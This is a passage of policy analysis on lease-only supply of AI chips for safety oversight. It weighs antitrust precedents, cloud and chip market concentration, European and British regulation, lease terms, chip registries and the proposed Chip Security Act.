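The rules also require the provider to open its own records to officials. United could inspect its customers, but nobody regularly inspected United.

Public supervision mattered because owning the meters had not been enough to make manufacturers report problems. In a proposal for stricter rules, the U.S. Postal Service (1995) admitted that it had been absorbing lost revenue even when a manufacturer had not reported a defect that it knew about or should have known about. An AI chip lessor would be in a similar position to the meter manufacturers, since other people would suffer most of the harm from a customer's misuse.

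The Postal Service adjusted some controls to the risk. The final rules in U.S. Postal Service (1995) based inspection frequency partly on the type of meter. When digital postage arrived, a Postal Service notice limited each device to $500 of stored postage until officials had data on its reliability. The agency later proposed to supply the security device inside the system only by lease and license the software to customers.

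Pitney Bowes dominated the American postage meter business for most of the twentieth century, and in 1959 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents to competitors. The ownership rule probably made entry harder, because it prevented a second-hand market and a newcomer needed official approval, secure repair facilities and a tracking system before it could supply its first customer. But Pitney Bowes also had valuable patents and a large sales force, so the rule may explain only a small part of its dominance. The rule applied to all authorised suppliers, and competitors such as Stamps.com later entered with systems that print postage from an ordinary computer.

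### Nuclear fuel after government ownership

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US government owned all special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Companies that ran private reactors leased their fuel from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress had declared government ownership essential to the common defence and security.

In 1964, Congress removed that declaration and ended the government's automatic title through the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, according to the statutory notes on the reference site CustomsMobile. The Act left the government's powers of control and regulation in place. A company could now own its fuel, but under the U.S. Code it still needed a licence to receive or transfer it. Johnson, who worked at the AEC, explained in *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966) that the Act also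 changed how the agency regulated and distributed the material.

Congress then phased out leasing for licensed reactors. Under the U.S. Code's *Domestic distribution of special nuclear material*, the AEC could supply reactor operators only by sale after the end of 1970, and it had to end their existing leases by 30 June 1973. The transition took almost nine years, which gave power companies time to find the money for fuel they had previously rented and gave the AEC time to develop rules for material it no longer owned.

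Private ownership opened only part of the business to competition. A power company could buy natural uranium from a private mine, but most reactors needed enriched uranium, and the AEC ran the only large American enrichment plants. According to a history of the AEC in an archive run by the advocacy group ICAAD, the 1964 Act let the agency sell enrichment as a service under long-term contracts starting in 1969. Customers owned their fuel but still depended on the government to enrich it.

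Congress thus decided that it could control a material used in nuclear weapons without owning it. This is strong evidence that public control does not require ownership, but nuclear fuel was easier to control than AI chips are. Few companies handled it, inspectors could weigh and count it, and nobody could copy it. Inspectors who know where every AI chip is may still not know what users are training on them.

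### Proof, alternatives and public authority

Apple and AWS had better evidence than Hilti or AT&T, but nobody in these cases had to prove a danger that had never occurred. Defective nails, malicious apps and violent posts all existed, so a court could ask how common they were and whether the supplier had reacted to them. The worst harms people fear from advanced AI have not happened, so a chip lessor would have to rely on forecasts and on tests of what models can do. It could reasonably say that waiting for a disaster would defeat the purpose of the policy. A rival could answer that any dominant company can predict a disaster if its customers are free to leave. Independent studies from before the policy began would therefore carry more weight than reports prepared for trial.

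The lessor's chances would also depend on who had to prove that a milder policy would work. IBM lost partly because nothing showed that specifications would fail to protect its machines, while Epic lost because it could not show in detail that its alternative would succeed. Under the newer approach used in Epic's case, a customer challenging lease-only supply would need a detailed plan for controlling chips after a sale, including its cost and how the designer would be paid for any continuing service. Such a plan would be hard to produce for an outsider who has never seen the designer's security systems.

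Official approval protects a supplier only if the authority requires the restriction. In 1957 the FCC announced that it would permit AT&T's revised ban to take effect, and for years it cited the ban when it answered inquiries. The commissioners still held in 1968 that the ban had been unlawful from the beginning, because AT&T had written it and the FCC had never ordered it. Providers of postage meters are in a much safer position because the rules forbid them to sell the meters. A chip designer that described its leasing policy to the government and heard no objection would be in a position closer to AT&T's.

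An AI chip lessor may have no suitable authority to turn to, whereas Hilti could have gone to the British authorities, which had the power to act against dangerous nails. The Bureau of Industry and Security can stop certain exports of chips, but no federal agency currently licenses training runs inside the United States. The lessor could report a customer who was planning a crime. If the customer was lawfully training a model that the lessor merely thought too dangerous, there might be nobody with the power to confirm or reject its judgement. An American court could treat that gap as a reason to give the lessor more freedom, but the engineers' case suggests that the remedy is to ask Congress to fill it.

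## How concentrated is computing power, and what would lease-only supply add?

United's lease terms broke the law in shoemaking, which it dominated, but not in tanning, where the government had not proved dominance. The effect of lease-only supply in AI would likewise depend on whether customers could go elsewhere. Three companies provide most of the world's cloud services, and Nvidia sells most of the AI chips available on the open market. Many of their customers already find it hard to switch, and a refusal to sell would leave them with even fewer options.

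### Shares of the cloud market

Synergy Research Group estimated that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Google's share had risen by three percentage points in a year, while the share held by Amazon's AWS had fallen by three (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). AWS still led with revenue of $46 billion (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*), or about 27% of the $168 billion.

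Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, gives AWS 28% of the world cloud market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google 14%, or 63% in total. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, reported a slightly higher total of 67% for the second quarter. The totals may differ because analysts disagree about which services to count. Belfield and Hua (2022), in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust*, put the three companies' combined share at 61%, so they have kept their lead for at least four years.

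*Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), covers the UK and the European Economic Area. It distinguishes infrastructure services, such as raw processing and storage, from platform services, which customers use to build and run applications.

| Market | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services worldwide, 2022 or slightly earlier | 32% | 21% | 8% |
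| Cloud services worldwide, reported in December 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| Infrastructure services, UK and EEA, 2024 | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| Platform services, UK and EEA, 2024 | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% |

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. The UK and European market for infrastructure services exceeds that even if all three shares are at the bottom of their ranges (30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825). Worldwide, the three companies contribute about 1,420, and the smaller providers add little.

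These figures are weak evidence of who rents out AI chips. The CMA found that customers cannot use AI-chip rental in place of ordinary cloud services, and that only a few customers, mostly AI developers, rented such chips. A company with a tiny share of the cloud market could therefore be an important supplier to AI developers. However, the CMA judged Microsoft, AWS and Google to be strong in AI computing, and other cloud companies to be much weaker.

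That judgement may already be out of date. SpaceX and the AI developer Anthropic first appeared among Synergy's ten largest cloud infrastructure companies in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business, has large data centres of its own. Anthropic mainly sells access to its models and rents much of its computing from others, so it adds few chips for developers to rent.

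### Shares of the AI chip market

Estimates for AI chips are rougher. In mid-2024, analysts at Mizuho Securities put Nvidia's share at between 70% and 95%. Google and Amazon were then keeping the chips they designed in their own data centres, so those chips were hard to count and it was debatable whether they belonged in the market.

Suppose that Nvidia makes 65 of every 100 AI chips, Google and Amazon make 25 for their own data centres, and other companies sell the remaining 10. Nvidia then makes 65% of all AI chips but 87% of those on sale. Its share is much smaller if the market includes all graphics processors. Belfield and Hua reported that Nvidia had only 20% of that market, against 62% for Intel, counting the simple processors built into ordinary computers.

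Judge Learned Hand faced the same problem in the Alcoa case of 1945. Alcoa's share of the aluminium market was over 90%, about 64% or about 33%, depending on whether he counted recycled metal and the metal Alcoa used in its own products. Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly too little. He chose the definition that gave 90%. A court might count Google's and Amazon's chips more readily now that both companies are moving into sales.

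### What the British and European authorities found

In July 2025 the CMA concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. Microsoft and AWS had significant market power and had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. One reason was egress fees, which providers charge customers for moving data out. Another was that each provider's services work differently, so a customer that leaves has to adapt its programs and retrain its staff. The CMA calculated that if these problems raised prices by 5%, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

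The CMA also cleared the discounts that many customers get for promising to spend a certain amount with one provider, because it found that rivals could profitably compete against those agreements. It found that free credits for new customers were not harming competition either, though they might if they grew. Both findings count against the idea that any long commitment to a large supplier shuts out its competitors.

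The investigators recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. The CMA's board chose voluntary action first. Under the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published in March, the two companies agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days once a customer decides to switch even one service. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to competitors' and to lower these fees for customers who use several clouds at once.

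According to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026), both companies had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres with Google's by October. The CMA now wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and move programs between clouds. It plans another update in spring 2027 and, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026), may still open a full investigation. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that in November it began collecting evidence from cloud developers on the remaining technical barriers.

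Microsoft faces a separate case about its business software. It sometimes charges AWS and Google more for programs such as Windows Server than it charges customers of its own cloud. The CMA has proposed strategic market status for this software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final ruling.

The EU went further on 8 December 2026, when the Commission made AWS and Azure the first cloud services subject to the Digital Markets Act, which regulates companies it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their size, their lead of nearly two decades and the technical features that make it hard for customers to leave. Neither service had met the act's usual numerical test, which relies partly on counting individual users. Those users are hard to count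 because cloud companies mostly sign contracts with businesses.

Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply or risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. They will have to let customers transfer data continuously and switch between the software services available on their clouds. Kirkwood points out that legislators wrote few of the act's other provisions with cloud computing in mind. The Commission is still investigating whether the act suits the industry.

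Another EU law, the Data Act, caps what a provider may charge a departing customer at the provider's own costs, and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. But it still allows proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. A customer two years into a five-year chip rental could move its files for free and still owe a large sum for the remaining three years. United's exit charge was also a charge for ending a contract early.

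### The American study and the inquiries into Nvidia

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of three partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars in the developers, which had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that the deals could make it more expensive for the developers to switch clouds and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

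Both developers soon found other suppliers. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure. The largest developers can evidently bargain with several clouds at once, even when one of those clouds is an investor. A small company that depends on one provider's software is much less able to do so.

Authorities in three countries, including France and the United States, have looked into Nvidia. French officials reportedly searched its offices in 2023, and the French competition authority later expressed concern about developers' dependence on CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. In 2024 news organisations reported that the US Department of Justice was asking whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought from its rivals. Neither the French nor the US inquiry had led to public charges by the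 end of 2025.

In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions on its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Those conditions required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The case was probably connected to the US-China trade dispute, because that November the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies.

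None of these inquiries examined a refusal to sell, because Nvidia sells its chips. The OECD's main concerns about AI computing include bundling, collusion and partnerships that escape merger review.

### What customers would lose if they could not buy

Ownership matters most to customers that use their chips steadily. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 to buy or $2 an hour to rent, and that power, space and upkeep cost its owner 50 cents an hour. Buying saves $1.50 an hour, so the customer recovers the price after about 26,700 hours. That is three years of continuous use, or six years if the chip stands idle half the time. Rents usually fall as chips age, so recovering the price would take longer. A company that serves a popular model all day might gain by buying, while a start-up that wants to train one model would do better to rent.

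Under lease-only supply, a user with steady demand would also have to rent, so it could no longer threaten to build its own cluster if the provider raised its price.

Lease-only supply would end second-hand sales, which would hurt customers who can make do with older chips, such as universities or companies that run small models. It would also hurt new rental companies. CoreWeave, which began by mining cryptocurrency and now rents out AI chips, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with its Nvidia chips as collateral. A company that leased its chips would have nothing comparable to pledge. It would also need the designer's permission to rent them to anyone else, and a designer that leased for the sake of safety would have good reason to restrict subletting.

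Critics of cloud regulation often point to such newcomers. The GWU Competition Lab's *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK* argues that the CMA overlooked how AI had brought in investment from Oracle, Nvidia and start-ups. The CMA did consider AI computing in its final decision, and concluded that it had not yet changed competition in ordinary cloud services. The critics have a better case on AI computing itself, because new providers have entered that market. But most of them entered by buying chips from Nvidia. Their success is evidence that AI chip rental can be competitive while the chip designer sells its chips, but it gives no reason to expect that rental would stay competitive if the designer stopped selling them.

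### Bargaining at renewal

A customer's bargaining position at renewal depends on what it would cost to switch providers. Suppose it pays $20 million a year and another provider offers the same service at the same price, but moving would cost $3 million. The current provider could charge almost $23 million for the next year, and leaving would still cost more. If the customer owned its chips, it could keep running them during the negotiation and pay only for power and upkeep.

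Egress fees are a small part of this cost for a large AI developer. At five cents per gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes would cost $50,000, less than a thousandth of the $139 million bill for the training run described earlier. According to the CMA, these fees affect small customers and those with a lot of stored data most. The reforms in Britain and the EU will therefore help an ordinary business more than a frontier developer.

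A developer's larger problem is finding another supplier with thousands of chips to spare, because demand often exceeds supply, as the OECD notes. If the available chips have a different design, the developer also has to adapt its software. Renting doesn't cause either problem, but it limits how long the developer can wait for a better offer, because it has to sign with a supplier before its current contract ends. If it owned its chips, it could wait a year.

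### Providers that compete with their customers

Google trains its own models and rents chips to other companies that do the same. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models, and they hold stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that rents from one of these three companies may be paying a competitor, which can see how many chips the developer uses and for how long. If a customer's usage rose from 1,000 chips to 20,000, the provider could guess that the customer had started training a new model, perhaps months before any announcement.

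United used its position in much this way, passing its employees' reports on rival machines to its research department. The American study of AI partnerships is weaker evidence because it showed that cloud companies had access to sensitive information, but not that they misused it.

The Digital Markets Act addresses this conflict by forbidding gatekeepers from using their business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. AWS and Azure must comply from June 2027. The rule will be hard to enforce because a manager who has seen a competitor's usage figures cannot forget them.

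A provider could also favour its own models when chips are short. Google already gives priority to its own frontier AI work when it allocates TPUs. Customers can accept that while they can still buy Nvidia's chips. If every supplier only rented out chips, a developer would need the consent of a company that might be selling a rival model before it could train its own.

The conflict arises when a company that rents out chips can monitor its customers and also develops AI. A lease for safety requires some monitoring, and the companies with the most chips to rent also develop AI. A company with no AI business would have little use for its customers' secrets, and a physical lease without remote monitoring would reveal few of them.

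### The power to stop other companies' work

When a chip seller cuts off a customer, the customer keeps the chips it already has. If it normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year, it will still have 80% of them after one year without new supplies and 60% after two. A cloud provider can cut off all the computing power it supplies to a customer at once, and Microsoft has cut off some of its services to an Israeli military unit. A chip designer that leased every chip it made would have that power over cloud companies as well as their customers.

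An accident in November 2026 gave some idea of what this would mean. According to Kirkwood, a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November disrupted government services, hospitals, schools and police forces. A deliberate suspension could be narrower, but could also last much longer.

People who want to restrain dangerous AI may welcome this concentration, since a regulator can supervise three companies more easily than three hundred. But the same companies could use their power for other ends, or a government could order them to. In 2024, large American providers held about 65% of the European cloud market and European providers held 15%, so if the US government ordered a European customer cut off, most of the alternatives would also be American.

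### The case for treating computing power as a utility

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose responding to concentration with rules like those for railways, telephone networks and electricity. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find that a few companies dominate chips and cloud computing, on which the rest depends. The harms they expect include high prices, lock-in, and dominant companies favouring their own products and copying those of their customers.

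They propose several remedies from utility law. Structural separation would bar a company that controls one layer from operating in another, so a cloud provider, for example, could not sell its own models. Non-discrimination and open-access rules would require a provider to serve competitors on the same terms as its own divisions, and rate regulation would limit its prices. Interoperability rules would make it easier to combine or change suppliers. They also suggest public options, such as a government-owned cloud.

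Their argument depends on rules set in advance working better than antitrust lawsuits. Lawsuits are slow, and those against United and Facebook each took five years or more. The European Commission needed just over a year to bring AWS and Azure under its advance rules. But advance rules save time only if an authority is willing to impose them. Britain has such a system too, yet three years after the cloud investigation began, AWS and Microsoft face no binding rule there on switching.

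Narechania and Sitaraman answer the objection that AI changes too quickly for regulation by arguing that the industry's structure is stable even though its products are not. Since 2022 this has held for cloud computing, where the same three companies still lead, but less so for chips, since Google now sells its own and Amazon plans to. A regulator that had designed a system in 2024 around Nvidia as the only important seller would already have to revise it.

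Rate regulation would be the hardest part, because a regulator would have to set a fair rent for chips whose value drops with each new generation. American judges have long avoided that kind of task. An equal-treatment rule is easier to apply, because an auditor can compare what a cloud company charges outsiders with what it charges its own AI division.

The argument for utility rules would be stronger under lease-only supply. An AI developer that finds renting computing power too expensive can now buy its own chips. If the dominant designer ended sales, the developer would depend on its supplier much as a household depends on its water company. But a duty to serve all customers equally would conflict with the purpose of a safety lease unless it allowed the supplier to refuse dangerous customers.

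### Narrower ways to oversee computing power

Belfield and Hua give a different reason to focus on compute, which is that authorities can measure and divide it more easily than the other sources of power in AI. Companies' data is hard to compare, and engineers can resign if a court transfers them to a competitor. By contrast, officials can count the chips in a data center, and a court can order their owner to sell them or share access. Leasing would simplify such an order in one respect, because the lessor would own all the chips and could sell each one to the customer already using it, as IBM had to do with its tabulating machines.

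Belfield and Hua also warn about agreements among chip companies on hardware security. Several designers might agree, for example, to build the same remote lock into their chips. They could do so lawfully, but a badly drafted agreement could exclude newcomers, perhaps by letting only the founding companies license the lock. The same danger would arise if designers agreed on common conditions for leasing.

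Heim and his colleagues expected that oversight would do little harm to competition if the duties covered only very large customers. The costs support this view. If identity checks and reporting cost $1 million for a customer that spent $139 million on computing, they would add about 0.7% to the bill. The same checks would ruin a start-up that spent $50,000 on computing, but the duties would not apply to it.

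Their expectation concerns duties on providers and does not support a ban on sales. A lease-only policy would apply both to a hospital that wanted eight chips for its own records and to a company that wanted 50,000. If the danger comes from the largest training runs, most of the customers who could no longer buy chips would never have posed that danger.

### Renting or too few suppliers?

The harms are easier to tell apart if one changes the number of suppliers and the right to buy separately.

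| Customer's situation | Many suppliers, all lease-only | One dominant supplier that sells | One dominant supplier that only leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to own chips | Cannot | Can, perhaps at a high price | Cannot |
| Wants cheap used chips | Finds none for sale | Can buy from earlier customers | Finds none for sale |
| Faces a higher rent | Can move, at some cost | Can buy instead | Must pay or do without |
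| Wants to keep its usage private | Can choose a supplier with no competing product | Can run its own chips | Must trust the supplier |
| Loses its supplier | Can go to another | Keeps the chips it has | Loses all its chips |

Renting by itself causes only the loss of ownership and of the second-hand market. With many suppliers, neither loss would do great damage, because competition would hold down rents on both old and new chips. Some customers would even be better off, such as AI start-ups that rent chips by the hour. They benefit in the same way as the small shoe factories for whose sake Judge Wyzanski kept leasing legal. But they could rent just as easily from a supplier that also sells chips.

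High prices and poor terms come mainly from having few suppliers. The British investigation found that cloud providers have market power and few customers switch providers, although any customer there is free to buy its own servers. A duty to sell would not have prevented those problems and would not fix them now.

Very few companies could afford to buy a frontier cluster. Ten thousand chips at $40,000 each cost $400 million before land, cooling and staff, so most frontier developers will rent much of their computing power with or without a ban on sales. A ban would affect them indirectly, by reducing the number of companies that own chips and compete to rent them out.

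The worst harms in the table require both conditions. A competitor that sees a customer's work, or a supplier that can halt that work, is a serious threat only if the customer cannot switch to another supplier and has no chips of its own.

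## Can safety control be kept without the terms that shut out rivals?

A lessor can monitor its machines without penalising customers who switch to a competitor. United Shoe used the same lease to do both, and the 1953 decree let it keep leasing once it dropped the terms that discouraged switching. A company leasing AI chips could include monitoring terms and leave out switching penalties from the start, although some terms are hard to classify because they serve both purposes.

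### Sorting the terms of a lease

| Term in a chip lease | Function | Reason, or what would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay at a named site | Oversight | The supplier can find them |
| Transfers and subletting need approval | Oversight | The supplier knows who holds and uses the chips |
| Inspection and metering | Oversight | The supplier can compare actual use with declared use |
| Cut-off on grounds stated in the contract | Oversight | The supplier can stop a banned use |
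| Long minimum term | Holds customers | Rivals must wait years to compete for the customer |
| Duty to use the supplier's chips at full capacity | Holds customers | The customer cannot move part of its work |
| Higher charge for leaving to a rival | Holds customers | The rival must offset the charge |
| Repairs included in the rent | Holds customers | Independent repairers lose the business |
| Customer lists | Both | Who sees them, and whether every buyer must supply one |
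| Repairs only by approved technicians | Both | Whether outsiders can qualify |
| Ban on connecting other companies' chips | Both | Whether tests show that the connection defeats monitoring |
| Right to take back unused chips | Both | Whether customers who also buy from rivals get the same deadline |
| Refusal to sell | Both | Whether a sale with tracking would give the same control |

A safety term should apply to customers in the same way whether or not they also use a rival's chips. If a supplier enforces a term only when a customer uses a competitor's product, as United did with its full-capacity clause, the term is probably there to keep customers from leaving.

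Nvidia already applies two of the mixed terms to neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It demands a list of their customers, with the capacity each needs, before it allocates any chips, and it can reclaim chips if a data centre runs behind schedule. Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026) takes this from a report in The Information, and Nvidia has not published the terms. A customer list can help Nvidia discover that a Chinese company is behind a rental. Nvidia can also learn from it which AI developers are growing and which neoclouds serve them, which would be useful to its sales staff. Nvidia could still check the customers if only a compliance team saw the lists.

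Even oversight terms can lock in customers if the supplier has too much discretion. For example, a lessor that must approve every transfer could refuse them all to protect demand for its newest chips. Stated grounds for refusal and a deadline for answering would limit that discretion. Long minimum lease periods don't help oversight and can weaken it, as in the seven-year rentals in Southeast Asia.

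### A lease of 1,000 chips

Suppose a supplier leases 1,000 chips to an AI developer for three years at $1,000 per chip per month. The rent is $1 million a month, or $36 million in total. The contract specifies the site, provides for metering and inspections, requires approval for subletting, and lets the supplier suspend service for listed uses. After 18 months, with $18 million of rent still to pay, a rival offers equally good chips for $800 a month each.

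One version of the contract has a discriminatory exit clause modelled on United's. Any customer that returns the chips early pays $100 per chip for transport and data wiping ($100,000 in total). A customer that switches to a rival also owes 25% of the remaining rent, for a total of $4.6 million. The other version has a neutral clause that charges any customer leaving early three months' rent ($3 million).

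The table gives the customer's total cost for the remaining 18 months.

| Customer's choice | Discriminatory clause | Neutral clause |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the chips | $18.0 million | $18.0 million |
| Takes the supplier's newer chips at $1,000 a month | $18.1 million | $21.0 million |
| Takes the rival's chips at $800 a month | $19.0 million | $17.4 million |
| Stops using AI chips | $0.1 million | $3.0 million |

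Under the discriminatory clause, the customer would lose $1 million by switching to a supplier that charges 20% less. To win the business, the rival would have to charge less than about $744 a month, compared with about $833 under the neutral clause.

The neutral clause makes some customers worse off, because they lose the cheap upgrade to the supplier's own newer chips. The supplier could win them back by lowering the rent on those chips, but then it would be competing on price, and a rival could respond with a lower offer.

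Three months' rent may also be more or less than the supplier loses. If the supplier took two months to find another customer, who then paid $900 a month per chip, it would lose $2,000 per chip while the chips stood idle and $1,600 per chip over the other 16 months, or $3.6 million for the whole lease. In a shortage, another customer might take the chips at once for the full rent, and the supplier would lose almost nothing. A charge based on the actual loss would be more accurate than a fixed cap, but customers could not know it in advance, and it would be harder to check because the supplier would hold most of the evidence.

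The supplier can find, meter and suspend the chips equally well under both versions, so it gives up no safety by choosing the neutral one. The exit charge would matter for safety only if it also applied when the supplier ended the lease. The supplier could then allege a banned use, collect $3 million and rent the chips to someone else the next day. To remove that temptation, the contract could have a third party hold the money until a reviewer confirmed the breach.

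### Rules that a supplier sets for itself

Nvidia is now trying to keep some control over chips it has sold. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must run its free Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It will also send inspectors to check chips on site, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relays a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

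The software should make it harder to move chips secretly from Malaysia to China, but it gives only a rough location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle with that radius covers more than four times the area of Singapore, so an inspector would still have to find the building. Nvidia also has not said when the requirement will start.

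As with its limit on neoclouds' Chinese business, Nvidia can impose these conditions because it controls the supply of new chips. But it decides the terms alone. If the software also reported how busy the chips were, Nvidia might notice when a neocloud began to move work to a competitor's hardware. Nvidia could also drop the requirement whenever it wanted, for example if it started to lose sales.

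### A legal duty on every provider

A statutory duty binds every provider, as the November 2026 rule on Chinese rentals does for data centres abroad, so a customer that fails one provider's checks cannot simply go to a less careful provider. A provider that follows such a rule also does not have to persuade a judge that safety was its real motive.

The duty to check customers and keep records costs small providers more per chip. If it costs each provider $2 million a year, a provider with 10,000 chips would pay $200 per chip, or 1.7% of the rent in the example above, while one with a million chips would pay $2. Congress could reduce the difference by exempting small rentals or by having an agency run the identity checks for all providers.

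Congress and an agency would decide what counts as a dangerous customer, and a provider that disagreed could challenge the rule in court. The main risk is that large suppliers would help write standards that suited their own systems, as AT&T did after the Carterfone decision. Postage meter rules avoid part of this problem by giving officials access to suppliers' records.

### Reviewing cut-offs

Neither a supplier's policy nor a legal duty helps a customer whose provider cuts it off by mistake or to hurt a competitor. The Supreme Court considered a similar cutoff in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their direct telephone lines to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, and refused to tell him why. Congress had told exchanges to police their members, but the Court held that this did not excuse the exchange from antitrust law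 when it had given Silver no notice of the charges or chance to answer them.

The exchange was a group of competing brokers, so the decision does not require a single cloud provider to hold hearings, but a contract or statute could. The provider would give written reasons for suspending a customer, and an independent reviewer would confirm or reverse the suspension within, say, ten days. Going to court can take as long, even in an emergency. Parler sued AWS in January 2021, and its site stayed offline for the ten days the judge took to rule.

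Whether the customer should keep its chips during the review depends partly on how many it has. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 1,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations in ten days, or 0.35% of a training run of 10^26 operations. A customer with 50,000 chips could complete about 17% of the run. A reasonable rule would therefore let small customers continue during the review and suspend large ones before it starts. It would need an exception for small customers already using a finished model to do harm, because they could do a lot of damage with a few chips.

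Independent review of a provider's decision to cut off a customer would do almost no harm to competition and would probably help it, since the provider would find it harder to invent a safety reason for cutting off a rival. It would make the public safer only indirectly, because customers who could appeal against the results of monitoring would have less reason to resist it. The reviewer would need to be independent of both the provider and the customer, and have enough technical knowledge to judge a suspicious training run.

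### Equal access

Equal-access rules, which Narechania and Sitaraman borrow from utility law, would stop a provider from favouring its own divisions. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) proposes a federal law that would combine such a neutrality requirement with know-your-customer checks, the separation of cloud businesses from their parent companies' other businesses, and rules to make switching providers easier. He drafted sample text for the statute. Under this law, a provider could presumably turn away customers who failed the checks but would have to apply the same checks to everyone.

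Equal access makes a false safety claim easier to detect, though it does not stop any dangerous use by itself. If a provider refused a start-up for poor security, an auditor could ask whether the provider's own AI division met the same standard.

The auditor would find prices harder to check. Ramzanali notes that the largest cloud companies hand out credits and negotiate private discounts with customers who promise to spend a certain amount, so similar customers may pay very different prices. A regulator would need access to those contracts. The rule could also discourage investment, a concern the Supreme Court raised in *Trinko*, although providers would still collect the rent.

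### Selling chips and keeping track of them

A registry could give authorities some of what a lessor would know, while letting customers own their chips. The manufacturer would register each chip under a unique number. When a chip was sold, both the buyer and the seller would confirm the sale, so that a seller could not invent a buyer. Owners would also report large rentals, thefts and chips they had destroyed.

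A deposit would encourage owners to keep the record accurate. If the deposit were 5% of the price, the first buyer of a $40,000 chip would pay $2,000, and whoever held the chip would get back $400 a year for five years as long as the registration was correct. Unclaimed deposits would alert investigators to missing chips. But $2,000 would not deter a smuggler who could resell the chip in China for a much larger profit.

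Under resale approval, an agency would check the buyer before approving a sale. The manufacturer should not make that decision, because used chips compete with its new ones. A 30-day wait would cost the seller of a $20,000 used chip only about $450 if the chip lost 24% of its value a year.

A requirement to get approval before resale would need a statute to bind later owners. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot use its patent rights to control a product after selling it. The seller can sue the first buyer for breaking a promise not to resell, but it usually has no contract with the next owner.

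A location check uses a chip's own replies to establish roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. To place it within 20 miles (about 32 kilometres), the reply would have to arrive in about a third of a millisecond. Slow equipment can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so a smuggler would have to copy the secret key to make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia.

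These measures preserve the second-hand market and the customer's option to own chips. With them, an agency can learn who owns a chip and roughly where it is, but not what the owner is training or who is using the chip over a network. The agency could add the metering methods described earlier, but someone would have to keep the owner from tampering with the meter. To stop a dangerous use, officials would need either a court order or a lock built into the chip.

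Governments can also limit the number and quality of chips they allow companies to sell. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. They would allow sales of chips no better than those China can make in quantity, and keep the American advantage at about eight or nine to one. At eight to one, China's total would be 25% larger than it is now if the American total stayed the same. Such a cap can limit a country's total computing power without monitoring individual customers, but without that monitoring it cannot stop one dangerous project.

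### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a version of these sale-based controls in the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) reports that the vote was 42 to 0. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding the act to the annual defence bill.

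Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism could be a location check, an on-site inspection or a declaration by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chip.

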